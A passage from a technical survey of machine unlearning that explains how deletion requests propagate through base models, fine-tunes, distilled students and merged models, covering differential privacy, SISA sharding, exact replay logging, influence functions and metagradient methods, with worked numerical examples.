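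This guarantee covers a descendant only if the record reached it by no other path. In the example, every route from d to F, G, M, S, T and A passes through B, so if the company trained B privately, the factor of 1.65 holds for all of them. It holds even for M, which the letter reaches by two routes, because both pass through the same B. It fails for F if the fine-tuning data contain another copy of the letter. If the company had trained two base models on C separately, each with ε = 0.5, and merged them, the two values of ε would add up to 1 and the factor would be e, about 2.72. Repeated records also weaken the guarantee. With ten copies of the letter in C, the factor is e^5, about 148, which is hardly any protection.

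Garg et al. and Cohen et al. both show that a holder can often leave a differentially private result unchanged after a deletion request. But if a holder always publishes a statistic after exactly 1,000 contributions, a single person's contribution may trigger publication, so Garg et al. choose the threshold at random.

Cohen and colleagues report an objection from Thudi and colleagues that unlearning isn't well-defined if a holder can do nothing and claim to have unlearned. Cohen and colleagues reply that if one person had almost no effect, there is almost nothing to undo. This reply is convincing for one person but fails when many people leave. If a holder publishes a differentially private count of 1,000 users and they all leave, the published count stays near 1,000, whereas retraining would bring it close to zero. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit, and say that differential privacy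 shouldn't protect a developer from an order to give up a model built on data taken without consent.

Differential privacy also does little to satisfy a request to remove a behavior, because a model may have learned that behavior from thousands of records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effects of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything of the kind those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite usage.

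### When a deletion exposes someone else

Even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a published median. Suppose five people earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, so the median is 50. If the person earning 70 asks for deletion, four values remain, and the paper's rule takes the lower of the middle two. The new median is 40, which is another person's salary.

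An exact median was never private, so the privacy failure could be due to the statistic rather than the deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore describe a task that is safe to publish once, which is to count the distinct values whose number of occurrences leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. One record changes this count by at most 1, so a little random noise hides the change.

Suppose each possible value occurs at most once among other people's records, and an attacker has added a multiple of three copies of every value. The attacker picks some values and deletes two copies of each. When divided by three, the number of copies of a picked value now leaves remainder 2 if someone else holds that value and remainder 1 if nobody else does. The attacker can therefore use the updated count to estimate how many of the picked values other people hold. The attacker then deletes a third copy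 of each to reset the count, and picks again. After enough rounds, the attacker can recover almost all the other records unless the noise is very large. For a modified task, the number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

These proofs concern specially built tasks, so they don't show that language models leak this much. But the attack applies to every definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including deletion-as-control. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement: someone who sees the original result and makes deletion requests should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what that result and the deleted values already reveal. The running total meets this requirement, because anyone who knows that the total was 21 and the deleted value was 10 can already work out that the remainder is 11. The requirement protects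 the people whose data remains, but not the person whose data is deleted, because an observer who sees only the totals before and after deletion, 21 and 11, can work out that the deleted value was 10.

Old and corrected models often circulate together, since a company can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Suppose it trained B with ε = 0.5 and then trains a replacement B′ without the letter, also with ε = 0.5. The letter affected only B, so its factor stays at 1.65. Everyone else's records went into both models, so their factor rises to 2.72 for someone who has both. After ten such corrections, with all eleven versions in circulation, it is e^5.5, or about 245. These are worst-case bounds and actual leakage may be far lower, but the guarantee weakens for the people whose records remain. Leaving B alone would have kept everyone's factor at 1.65 but failed the retraining standard.

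The old version can also get back into the lineage. If a developer averages B + f, a fine-tune of the old base, with B′ + g, a fine-tune of the corrected one, the result is

B′ + (B − B′)/2 + (f + g)/2,

which restores half of whatever the correction changed in the weights.

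## Exact deletion within one recorded training run

Retraining B without the letter is expensive, but a developer who expects deletion requests can save extra information during the original run, such as intermediate sums, old copies of the weights or the exact order of the data. The developer has to plan this before training, so it can't help with a model whose developer saved nothing.

### Provenance inside a regression

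*PrIU* (Wu, Tannen and Davidson, 2020) extended provenance polynomials from queries to two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression. The first predicts a number from a weighted sum of a record's features, and the second uses similar sums to predict a category. Both can learn their weights through many small corrections, as language models do.

A linear regression with a single weight w shows how the method works. Each record has a feature x and a correct answer y, and the model predicts wx. A training step on a batch of n records replaces w with

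w − (2η/n) × (w·Σx² − Σxy),

where η controls the size of the step and the sums run over the batch. What a record adds to this step depends on the current w, but neither of the two sums contains w. The developer can therefore save both sums for every batch during training. To delete a record, the developer subtracts its x² and xy from the sums of each batch that contained it, lowers n, and runs through the steps again with the corrected sums.

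Suppose a batch contains the (x, y) pairs (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 9). The sums of x² and xy are 14 and 33. Deleting the third record leaves 5 and 6. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the first step takes w to 0.6 instead of 2.2. The developer does not need to reread the two remaining records, so the method saves the most work when batches are large and deletions are few.

With many features, x² becomes a matrix of products of features. Wu and colleagues give each record a label and multiply the labels whenever they multiply the matrices:

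(p∗X)(q∗Y) = pq∗XY.

The trained weights then take a form such as

p²q∗u + qr⁴∗v + ps∗z,

where u, v and z are lists of numbers. Deleting the record labeled r sets r to 0 and the other labels to 1, which leaves u + z. In practice, the method gets the same result from the saved sums and never writes out the whole expression.

Logistic regression is harder because each correction passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, so the weights can't be separated from the data. Wu and colleagues approximate the main part of the curve with a million short straight segments. On each segment the correction is linear in the weights, so the developer can save sums as before. The method also saves which segment each record fell on at each step. It keeps using those segments after a deletion, although the new weights might put some records on different ones. They prove that the resulting error is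 small when the segments are short and only a small share of the data is deleted.

When less than 1% of the records were deleted, the method was up to about 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and up to about 23 times faster for logistic regression. These speedups don't count the time spent saving the sums. Even with 20% of the records deleted, the updated models were as accurate as retrained ones. The method usually needed no more than five times the memory of ordinary retraining, but its memory use grows with the number of features and training steps. For a logistic regression on small photographs, with about 30,000 weights, it used about 34 times as much memory as retraining and was only 2.6 times faster.

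For linear regression, the result matches a rerun of the same batches without the record, apart from rounding and any error from compressing the saved matrices. But it doesn't have causal exactness, because the developer uses the deleted record in the subtraction, as in the running-total example. The saved sums also contain the record until the developer corrects them.

The method doesn't extend directly to deep networks, because it can only track matrix addition and multiplication. A deep network applies a nonlinear function in every layer, and each layer's input depends on the weights of the layers before it, so no fixed sum over the records can replace the data. Even with an approximation like the one for logistic regression, the memory needed for billions of weights would be enormous. Wu and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

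### Shards, slices and checkpoints

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) present SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which limits which weights a record can affect. To delete a record, the developer can retrain only those weights, without working out how the record changed them.

The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. The developer also divides each shard into slices and trains its model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. To delete a record, the developer returns the one model that used it to the last checkpoint before the record's slice was added and retrains from there without the record.

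Suppose 1,200 records are split into four shards of 300, each shard is split into three slices of 100, and each stage of training makes one pass over its data. The amount of computation a deletion requires depends on which slice contains the record.

| Slice with the deleted record | Stages to repeat | Records to process |
|---|---|---|
| Third | Third | 299 |
| Second | Second and third | 199 + 299 = 498 |
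| First | All three | 99 + 199 + 299 = 597 |

The original training processed 4 × (100 + 200 + 300) = 2,400 records, counting repeats. A deletion processes about an eighth as many at best and about a fifth as many on average. With k shards and r slices per shard, the best-case reduction is a factor of k(r + 1)/2. Most of the reduction comes from sharding, since slicing alone reduces the average number of records processed by a factor of at most 1.5.

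The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. With 20 shards and 60 requests scattered at random, about 95% of the shards would contain at least one deleted record. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the saving disappeared at about three requests per shard.

Sharding can also make predictions worse, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the correct label was among its five best guesses 19 percentage points less often. Bourtoule and colleagues got much smaller losses on another image task by starting every model from a base trained on public data, but SISA can then delete only the data added after the base.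 If the company used SISA to make F from B, it could remove F's fine-tuning records but not the letter.

With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, the developer must store about 1,000 checkpoints as well as the remaining training data. In return, the models left after a deletion have the same distribution as if SISA had trained them without the deleted record. They aren't guaranteed to match a single model trained in the ordinary way, and users have to trust the developer to follow the procedure.

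Exact deletion with SISA can also fail when people choose what to delete after seeing the models. Suppose the published models reveal which records are in the first shard, and the owners of exactly those records ask for deletion. That shard is now empty, whereas a fresh run of SISA would have spread the remaining records over all the shards. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a practical attack on SISA that exploits this dependence of deletion requests on the models. SISA's reduction in retraining also does not carry over to distillation. If all the models together teach a student, a deletion from one shard requires retraining the whole student, as Quan, Li and Montana (2025) note in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation*.

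### Replaying a run with empty slots

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trains one model in nearly the usual way, but records the run precisely enough to repeat it bit for bit. Training processes records in small groups called microbatches, and may add up the results of several before updating the weights. For each microbatch, the program logs 32 bytes, including the random seed, the learning rate (which sets the size of the update), the update number and a checksum. A separate file lists the records' identifiers in order. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the log and the list took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

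When a deletion request arrives, the developer copies the training data without the deleted records, returns to a checkpoint from before the run first used any of them, and replays the log from there. The program replaces each deleted record with dummy text that has zero weight, so it contributes nothing. The record's identifier stays in the log, which could be a privacy problem if the identifier is, say, an email address, so Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers with coded ones.

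Leaving an empty slot gives a different model from closing the gap. Suppose each update uses two records and the original order was

(1, 2), (3, d), (4, 5).

Replay with an empty slot uses the batches (1, 2), (3, –), (4, 5). Repacking the remaining records gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5). Record 4 then shares an update with record 3 instead of record 5, and the random numbers and learning rate may differ too. Both runs use the same data but generally end with different weights, as they did in all four of Abdullah X's comparisons on a 160-million-parameter model.

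Replaying the recorded run without d and training afresh on repacked data are both reasonable ways to determine what the model would have been without d. The replay is causally exact for the recorded run, since neither the starting checkpoint nor any later step used the deleted text. But it may not be distributionally exact if the standard is fresh training on repacked data.

Even with empty slots, the developer must settle some details in advance. If training averaged the loss over the records in a microbatch, removing one record would change how much the others count, so Abdullah X sums the losses instead. If a deletion removes every record from an update, the replay skips that update, because the training algorithm could otherwise change the model's weights without any data.

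In the largest test, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the records used to continue training the 2.8-billion-parameter model. All 2,775,208,960 parameters of the replayed model and the internal state of its training algorithm matched those of a reference run, which also gave the deleted records zero weight but kept them in its data store. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison could miss a bug in the shared part.

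This replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original 3,183. When the deleted records are scattered, one of them usually comes near the start. If m of them are at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer must replay about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint just before the first one. That is half the run for one record and 95% for 20. If the letter occurs once in C, the company might avoid half the computation needed to retrain B, but with many requests it would avoid almost none.

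Abdullah X tested the method only on single graphics processors with fixed software. Training across many processors adds sources of variation, and nobody has shown that this method can reproduce such a run exactly. The tests also started from models that other developers had trained, so the guarantee doesn't cover the earlier training data. Each test handled only one deletion request. The developer would also have to delete or replace every checkpoint saved after the run first used the record.

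An exact deletion may not visibly change the model's behavior. In a test on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, Abdullah X deleted 400 of 4,000 question-and-answer records. The model's score for favoring the right answers to those questions barely changed. The model may have learned little from the records in the first place, but Abdullah X didn't measure this.

### When a deletion lets another record in

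SISA and replay both assume that deleting a record leaves the rest of the training set unchanged. But rerunning a near-duplicate filter after a deletion can let in a record it previously excluded, as with the letter and its second copy. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* shows that this can happen even when the deleted record was never in the training set.

The paper studies a rule that puts records in a fixed order and excludes any record similar to an earlier one, even if the earlier one was also excluded. Suppose the order is a, b, c, where b is similar to both a and c, but a and c are not similar to each other. Only a enters training. If someone deletes b, c would enter too, so the developer must have kept c to match what the full procedure would now produce.

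How much the developer must keep depends on how many deletions it has promised to handle. A record blocked by four earlier similar records can't enter after only three deletions, so a developer who promises three can discard it. The record won't be needed later either, because each deletion uses up one of the three and removes at most one of the records blocking it.

For models that depend only on sums over the training data, such as the regression above, the developer can keep a formula. Let x_a be 1 if someone has deleted a and 0 otherwise, and let t_a be what a adds to the sum when it is in the training set. For the three records, the total is

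t_a(1 − x_a) + t_b(1 − x_b)x_a + t_c(1 − x_c)x_b.

The last term includes c only if b has been deleted and c has not. Setting x_b to 1 gives t_a(1 − x_a) + t_c(1 − x_c), which is the correct formula for a and c alone. Like Grädel and Tannen's labels for absent arrows, the formula accounts for missing records. The developer can multiply it out and drop every term that involves more deletions than promised. After each deletion request, the shortened formula is exactly what the developer would get by starting again with the remaining records and the remaining number of deletions.

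This guarantee holds only if the order, features and similarity judgments stay fixed, and it doesn't cover language models. The formula can also take more space than the records it replaces. For example, regression on records with 768 features needs sums with more than 500,000 entries, so keeping the excluded records that could still enter may take less space.

The paper also proves that promising one more deletion can sharply increase what the developer must keep. In its smallest example, two excluded records each contain four private plus or minus signs. A shared record blocks both, and each also has its own blocker. A developer who promises one deletion can discard both excluded records, since neither can enter. With two deletions, either could enter, and the retrained model would then reveal its four signs. The developer doesn't know which record that will be, so it must keep all eight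 signs. The current model is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine how much to store.

The paper tried 51 similarity cutoffs on 1,001 questions from the forum AskUbuntu. At 13 of them, some excluded records would, if deleted, let in another record. At a cutoff of 0.90, this was true of 50 of the 497 excluded records. But two language models both judged the questions to have the same meaning in only an estimated 0.01% of the pairs above that cutoff. A sensible duplicate filter probably wouldn't use that cutoff, so it is still unknown how often deleting an excluded record has this effect in practice.

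Keeping excluded records conflicts with a duty to erase personal data that the developer no longer needs. The developer would be storing people's data without training on it, only so that someone else's deletion request could be met exactly. It may have to keep more of this data as it promises more deletions. SISA and replay have a similar problem because both need the remaining training data long after the original run finishes.

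A developer could avoid storing the excluded records by never adding them to the training data. Deleting b would then leave c out, so the model would no longer match a full rerun of the filter and the training. This seems a reasonable trade when the aim is to protect the person who asked for the deletion, because b's content is gone either way and its only remaining effect is that c is missing.

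## Estimating influence through several training stages

Even if the company removes the letter from B exactly, it still has to deal with F, G, M, S, T and A. Before rebuilding them, it may want to know how much the letter changed each one. Researchers estimate this by calculating how a model's output would change if one training record counted slightly less, and then how that change would affect the next model. The best estimates are very accurate for a single stage of training, but much less accurate, or untested, across several.

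### The influence of one record

Each training record has a weight that multiplies its loss. The weight is normally 1, and setting it to 0 deletes the record. A record's influence on an output is the derivative of that output with respect to the record's weight, evaluated at 1. Subtracting the influence from the output estimates what the output would be without the record.

Suppose a teacher model learns one number, the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, which is 6. If the last record has weight w, the teacher learns

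(12 + 12w)/(3 + w).

The derivative at w = 1 is 1.5, so the estimate after deletion is 4.5, but the true answer is 4. The estimate is poor because it assumes the mean changes linearly as the weight falls from 1 to 0, and removing one record out of four is a big change. With 1,000 records, the estimated change in the mean would be off by only 0.1%.

Large models have no such simple expression. The influence function, which comes from statistics, gives the derivative of the trained weights θ as

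dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the record's loss, which describes how that loss changes with each model weight. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around θ. In the example, if the loss is half the squared error, g is 6 − 12 = −6 and H is 4, which again gives 1.5.

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Language model training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may work poorly on such models. H also has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

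### Differentiating through the training run

The alternative is to differentiate through the training steps. Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the next record. If the records are 12 and then 4, the model goes to 6 and then to 5. To find the influence of the 12, we work backward. The last step halves any earlier change, and the first step moved the model by 6, so the influence is 3. Deleting the 12 does lower the result by 3, from 5 to 2. If the 12 came second, its influence would be 5. The influence function can't capture this difference because it doesn't depend on the order of the records.

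*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made this backward calculation practical for models with up to 2 billion parameters. The calculation produces a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the whole training process. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) used metagradients to predict the effects of deleting training records. Their program starts from the output of interest and works backward through the training run, reloading or recomputing the weights at each step and adding up each record's contribution.

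They tested the predictions by retraining models without random sets of records and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. For a small image model with 1% of its data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version and compared four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retrained models.

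| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final weights, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the random numbers, so MAGIC predicts the result of the same run with an empty slot in place of the record, as in Abdullah X's replay. The retraining standard, however, covers the whole distribution of models that training might produce. Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several runs estimates the mean of that distribution, but Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found records that change the distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean.

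MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass for each question about the model, and each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by running passes on weighted sums of questions and estimating the separate answers from them, but the estimates are much less accurate. With a pass for every question, the best correlations were 0.91 for an image model with 10 million parameters and 0.995 for a language model with 92 million. With 50 passes for 500 questions, they fell to 0.34 and 0.39.

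Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight has a small and regular effect. Ordinary training often isn't, so Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes treat the first few hundred steps as a fixed starting point, which excludes the data in those steps from the estimate. The estimates also become less accurate as more data is removed. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues found that accuracy for the image model dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%.

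Most of these tests removed records at random, whereas someone who wants to remove a behavior would choose the most influential ones. Quirke and colleagues tested this kind of targeted removal on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This suggests the ranking is useful for removing a behavior, at least when the behavior comes from a fine-tuning dataset that the developer has.

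### From teacher to student

A record can change a student in two ways, through the teacher and through the student's own training data. If t is what the teacher learned, s is what the student learned and w is the record's weight, the chain rule gives

ds/dw = (∂s/∂t) × (dt/dw) + ∂s/∂w.

The first term is the student's sensitivity to the teacher times the change in the teacher. The second is the effect of any direct use of the record.

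Suppose a student averages three labels from the teacher above with one label of its own, 10. It predicts

(6 + 6 + 6 + 10)/4 = 7.

Deleting 12 moves the teacher from 6 to 4 and the student from 7 to 5.5, so the student changes by three quarters as much as the teacher. Errors in the teacher's estimate carry over to the student in the same proportion. With the estimate of 4.5 for the teacher instead of 4, the student's prediction would be 5.875 instead of 5.5.

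If the student's own label had been the same record, 12, the student would have predicted 7.5. Correcting only the teacher would lower this to 6. Deleting the student's copy as well would lower it to 4.

For longer chains, the total sensitivity is the product of the sensitivities along each route, summed over all routes. If fine-tuning carries all of a change in B's weights into F but only 40% of it into G, then M, the average of F and G, receives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 70% of the change.

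### Influence functions for fine-tunes

The difficulty with fine-tuning is finding the sensitivity to the base's weights. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) presented an early method. When the developer freezes the base and trains only new layers on top, the chain rule gives the sensitivity directly. When fine-tuning changes all the weights, the base is only a starting point. If the loss had a single minimum, fine-tuning would reach it from any start, and the base would have no influence on the result. Real networks have many minima and usually end up near where they began, so Chen, Si and colleagues add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss, equal to α times the squared distance from the base's weights.

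The student above shows what the penalty does. Its prediction is the value of s that minimizes

(s − 10)² + 3(s − 6)²,

so it behaves like a fine-tune with α = 3, and α/(1 + α) = ¾ of the teacher's change passes on. With α = 0.01, only about 1% would. The method therefore depends on a number that the developer never used in the actual fine-tuning.

Chen, Si and colleagues tested influence estimates on small image networks by removing pretraining images one at a time and repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.62 and 0.47 on two datasets with the base frozen during fine-tuning, and 0.40 when fine-tuning changed all the weights. Tripling the fine-tuning data and steps reduced the average influence of a pretraining image from 0.22 to 0.15.

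Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extended the method to language models. They tested it on a 560-million-parameter model by checking whether the highest-ranked sentences contained the fact the model was asked about. Accounting for both stages worked better than using only the fine-tuned model, but the results were far from perfect.

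Bao and colleagues also asked a 3-billion-parameter model where fortune cookies came from, and it answered China. According to the Wikipedia article with the highest score, the cookies aren't a tradition in China, and a similar one comes from Kyoto. The article is clearly relevant, but it seems an unlikely cause of the wrong answer. They didn't delete any records and retrain. Their formula omits a factor of α that the chain rule requires. This doesn't affect the ranking, but the scores don't give the size of the change from a deletion as a result.

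In principle, a developer could get better estimates by treating pretraining and fine-tuning as one long run and differentiating through both. Doing this requires checkpoints from the base model's training, which developers of open-weight models often don't release. The language-model tests of MAGIC described above all start from a fixed pretrained model, so they measure only the influence of fine-tuning data.

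### Sampled text, filters and many small effects

The chain rule applies only if each stage's result changes smoothly with the result of the stage before it. Distillation on the teacher's probabilities can meet this condition, because a slight change in the teacher slightly changes the student's labels. Distillation on text sampled from the teacher does not meet it, because a slight change in the teacher either replaces a sampled word with a different one or leaves it the same.

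Suppose B names the letter's author with probability 4%, and deleting the letter would lower this to 3%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes the name if the number is below 0.04. Deletion changes the text only if the number falls between 0.03 and 0.04. For almost any particular draw, a tiny change in the letter's weight doesn't change the text, so the derivative is 0. But over 10,000 draws, deletion would remove the name about 100 times.

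The solution is to differentiate the probability of each text instead of the text itself. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) use this in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* to train a model that generates training data for another model, the student. They score each synthetic text x by its influence r(x) on the student, computed with a metagradient, and make high-scoring texts more likely. In one test, they trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases wrote a QR code into GPT-2's weights.

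The same idea could connect the student to a record in the generator's own training data. If p(x) is the probability that the generator writes x, the record's influence on the student's average output is roughly the average of

Σ r(x) × d log p(x)/dw

over the synthetic datasets that the generator might have written. Thrush and colleagues supply r(x), and a metagradient through the generator's training could supply the other factor. But nobody appears to have published a test of the two together, or any other working method for tracing a student's behavior to its teacher's training records.

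Related work covers only part of the path from a training example to a descendant model. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces a model for tabular data back to 5,000 synthetic tasks, but no further. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (2025) uses influence functions to weight each example when training a student model. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) argues that attribution becomes ambiguous when developers discard the record of how each synthetic item was made.

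Attribution is also difficult when a model trains on its own samples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning. Several methods identified, at about four to five times the chance rate, the steps at which training had occurred. But a control that measured only gradient size and ignored the behavior did equally well. The methods had found when the model was learning, but not which samples taught it the behavior.

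Filters can cause a more abrupt change than sampling. Suppose the student's developer discards any teacher label below 5. Before the deletion, the teacher's labels are 6 and the student predicts 7. After the deletion, the teacher's labels are 4, so the filter removes them. The student then has only its own label, 10, and its prediction rises to 10 instead of falling to the chain rule estimate of 5.5.

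Many small effects can also add up to a large one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies students that pick up a teacher's preference, such as a love of cats, from 10,000 number sequences that never mention it. Suppose each sequence raises the chance that the student names cats by 0.005 percentage points, so that together they raise it by 50 points. An estimate with an error of 0.05 points per sequence would be useless for any single sequence. If the errors were independent, they would mostly cancel in the total, leaving an error of about 5 points, but an error shared by all the sequences would not cancel. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) answers "not reliably" in its full title.

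### Sketching a training run

Adding up separate influences also fails when records overlap. If C contains two copies of the letter, deleting either one alone may change almost nothing, while deleting both removes what B learned from them. A better estimate would include a term for each pair of records, each group of three and so on, but a corpus of a trillion records has too many pairs to store.

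*How to sketch a learning algorithm* compresses these terms. Suppose three records have effects a, b and c, and we store only their sum after multiplying each by a random sign, +1 or −1. Multiplying that sum by a's sign gives a plus two terms, ±b and ±c, which average to 0 over many random choices of signs. The method applies the same principle to pairs and larger groups, using random complex numbers instead of signs. A modified training run computes the sums directly, so the developer never has to list the terms. Unlike MAGIC, the method doesn't require a new pass through training for each question.

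The paper proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the terms for larger groups shrink fast enough, an assumption it calls stability. The number of sketches needed grows as 1/ε², where ε sets the size of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. With ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the proof give more than 80,000 sketches, each at least as large as the model. The formulas probably overestimate the number needed, since the paper's own test used 500.

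That test used microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names. The task was to predict the model's loss on "max" if training had left out all 18 names containing an x. Predictions that included the joint influence of pairs and groups of three names were better than those that only added up each name's separate influence. The paper doesn't establish how stability changes with model or dataset size.

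The test covered only one stage of training, but the theorem applies to any smooth calculation on the model's weights, which could in principle include fine-tuning B into F. The company would have to repeat the fine-tuning for every sketch, and the two stages together would have to be stable. Even then, the company would get only a prediction of how F would have behaved without the letter. F would be unchanged, and the sketches would be further artifacts descended from the letter.

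## Deletion algorithms for linked teachers, students and inherited models

To correct F and the other descendants, the company needs a method that covers a whole family of models. Some published methods have exact guarantees, but only if the developer divides up the data and the models before training. Others can correct models that are already linked, but they either suppress a behavior without removing the record's influence or rely on estimates of how far that influence has spread.

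### Giving each student its own teachers

Deleting an example from a SISA ensemble requires retraining any student the ensemble has taught. The student's labels are usually the average of all the teachers' predictions, so they change whenever one teacher changes. Splitting the student into an ensemble doesn't avoid full retraining, because every model in it trained on those labels.

PURGE, the method of Quan and colleagues, gives each student its own teachers. Suppose there are eight teachers and four students, each a separate small model in its ensemble. Student 1 learns only from teachers 1 and 2, student 2 only from teachers 3 and 4, and so on. The developer splits each student's data into as many chunks as it has teachers, and trains student 1 in two steps:

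1. Teacher 1 labels the first chunk. The student trains on it, and the developer saves a checkpoint.
2. Teachers 1 and 2 label the second chunk together, and the student trains on both chunks.

If someone deletes a record from teacher 2's data, the developer retrains teacher 2, relabels the second chunk, returns student 1 to its checkpoint and repeats step 2. If the record was in teacher 1's data, the developer relabels both chunks and retrains student 1 from the beginning. The other three students stay the same in both cases.

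Step 1 processes one chunk and step 2 processes two, so the original training processes three chunks per student and 12 in all. A deletion from teacher 2 means processing two chunks again, and a deletion from teacher 1 means three, for an average of 2.5. If every student had learned from all eight teachers, any deletion would mean repeating all 12, so PURGE is 12/2.5 = 4.8 times faster. For N students with c teachers each, and r slices in each chunk, the speed-up is

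N × (6c² r + 6c) / (4c² r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3).

The fraction is always between 1 and 1.5, so nearly all the speed-up comes from having many students. Eight students with one teacher each would give a speed-up of 8, while one student with eight teachers would give only 1.4 (with r = 1).

Quan and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits with 32 teachers and 100 deletion requests. With 32 students, PURGE was about 32 times faster, as predicted. These times exclude retraining the teacher and relabeling. Relabeling small images takes little time, but it would take much longer if each label were a page of text from a large language model.

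The students were about as accurate as those that learned from all the teachers, scoring 97.16% against 97.08% on the digits and 83.09% against 83.44% on photographs of house numbers. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, both types of student scored 26–27%, but the teachers scored only 30.5%, so this result is weak evidence about capable models. Adding teachers gradually was important. A single student lost 7.35 percentage points on the house numbers when it learned from 32 teachers one at a time, compared with 0.18 when each new teacher joined the earlier ones.

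PURGE has the same guarantee as SISA, but the guarantee covers only one generation of students. If the developer distills the four students into one model, every label depends on all of them again, and any deletion requires retraining that model from scratch. The company in the running example also can't use PURGE, because it trained B as a single model and has no separate teachers to assign.

### Shards that teach one another

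IDSISA, by S K and colleagues, uses distillation to limit how much accuracy a SISA ensemble loses after a deletion. The models whose shards did not contain the deleted record help teach those whose shards did.

Using other shards' models as teachers creates dependencies that SISA does not have. Suppose someone deletes a record from shard 1, and the models for shards 2, 3 and 4 help retrain model 1. If someone later deletes a record from shard 2, that record has already influenced model 1 through model 2. IDSISA therefore keeps a dependency graph, with an arrow from each teacher to each model it helped retrain. For each deletion request, it finds the shards that contain the record and all shards reachable from them by following the arrows. Together these form the reachability closure. IDSISA returns each model in this set to a checkpoint from before the deleted record could have affected it,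 retrains it using only teachers from outside the set, and updates the arrows.

With four shards and one deletion from each in turn, the set grows every time.

| Deletion from | Models to retrain | Teachers available |
|---|---|---|
| Shard 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Shard 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Shard 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Shard 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |

S K and colleagues prove that this gives causal exactness for any sequence of deletion requests. Models outside the closure never trained on the record or learned, even indirectly, from a model that did. Each model in the closure restarts from a clean checkpoint and learns only from models outside it.

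The tests of IDSISA used small color photographs in ten classes, divided into ten shards. IDSISA took 81.2 minutes to delete all 5,000 cat photographs in a single request, while SISA took 86.7. Accuracy on the other classes was 84.7% with IDSISA and 83.2% with SISA. In a series of eight such class-based requests, five pulled in extra shards, and two required retraining all ten. In total, the program retrained 61 models, although only 48 had the deleted data in their own shards. These counts may not be reliable, because the published log shows no arrows after the first request, yet the second request pulled in two extra shards, which is impossible without arrows.

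The proof covers the models' weights but not the assignment of records to shards. IDSISA uses a preliminary model trained on all the data to place records in the same shard if people are likely to delete them together. The assignment therefore still depends on the deleted records.

S K and colleagues acknowledge this imprint of the deleted data on the shard assignment. When they recomputed the assignment without the cats, 6.2% of the remaining images moved to a different shard. The cats were a tenth of the dataset, so removing a single record would probably move very few images, but the original assignment would still derive partly from that record. They propose differentially private clustering as a remedy but didn't implement it, and it would also require the preliminary model to be private or trained on other data. Random assignment, as in SISA, avoids the problem, but each deletion request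 then affects more shards.

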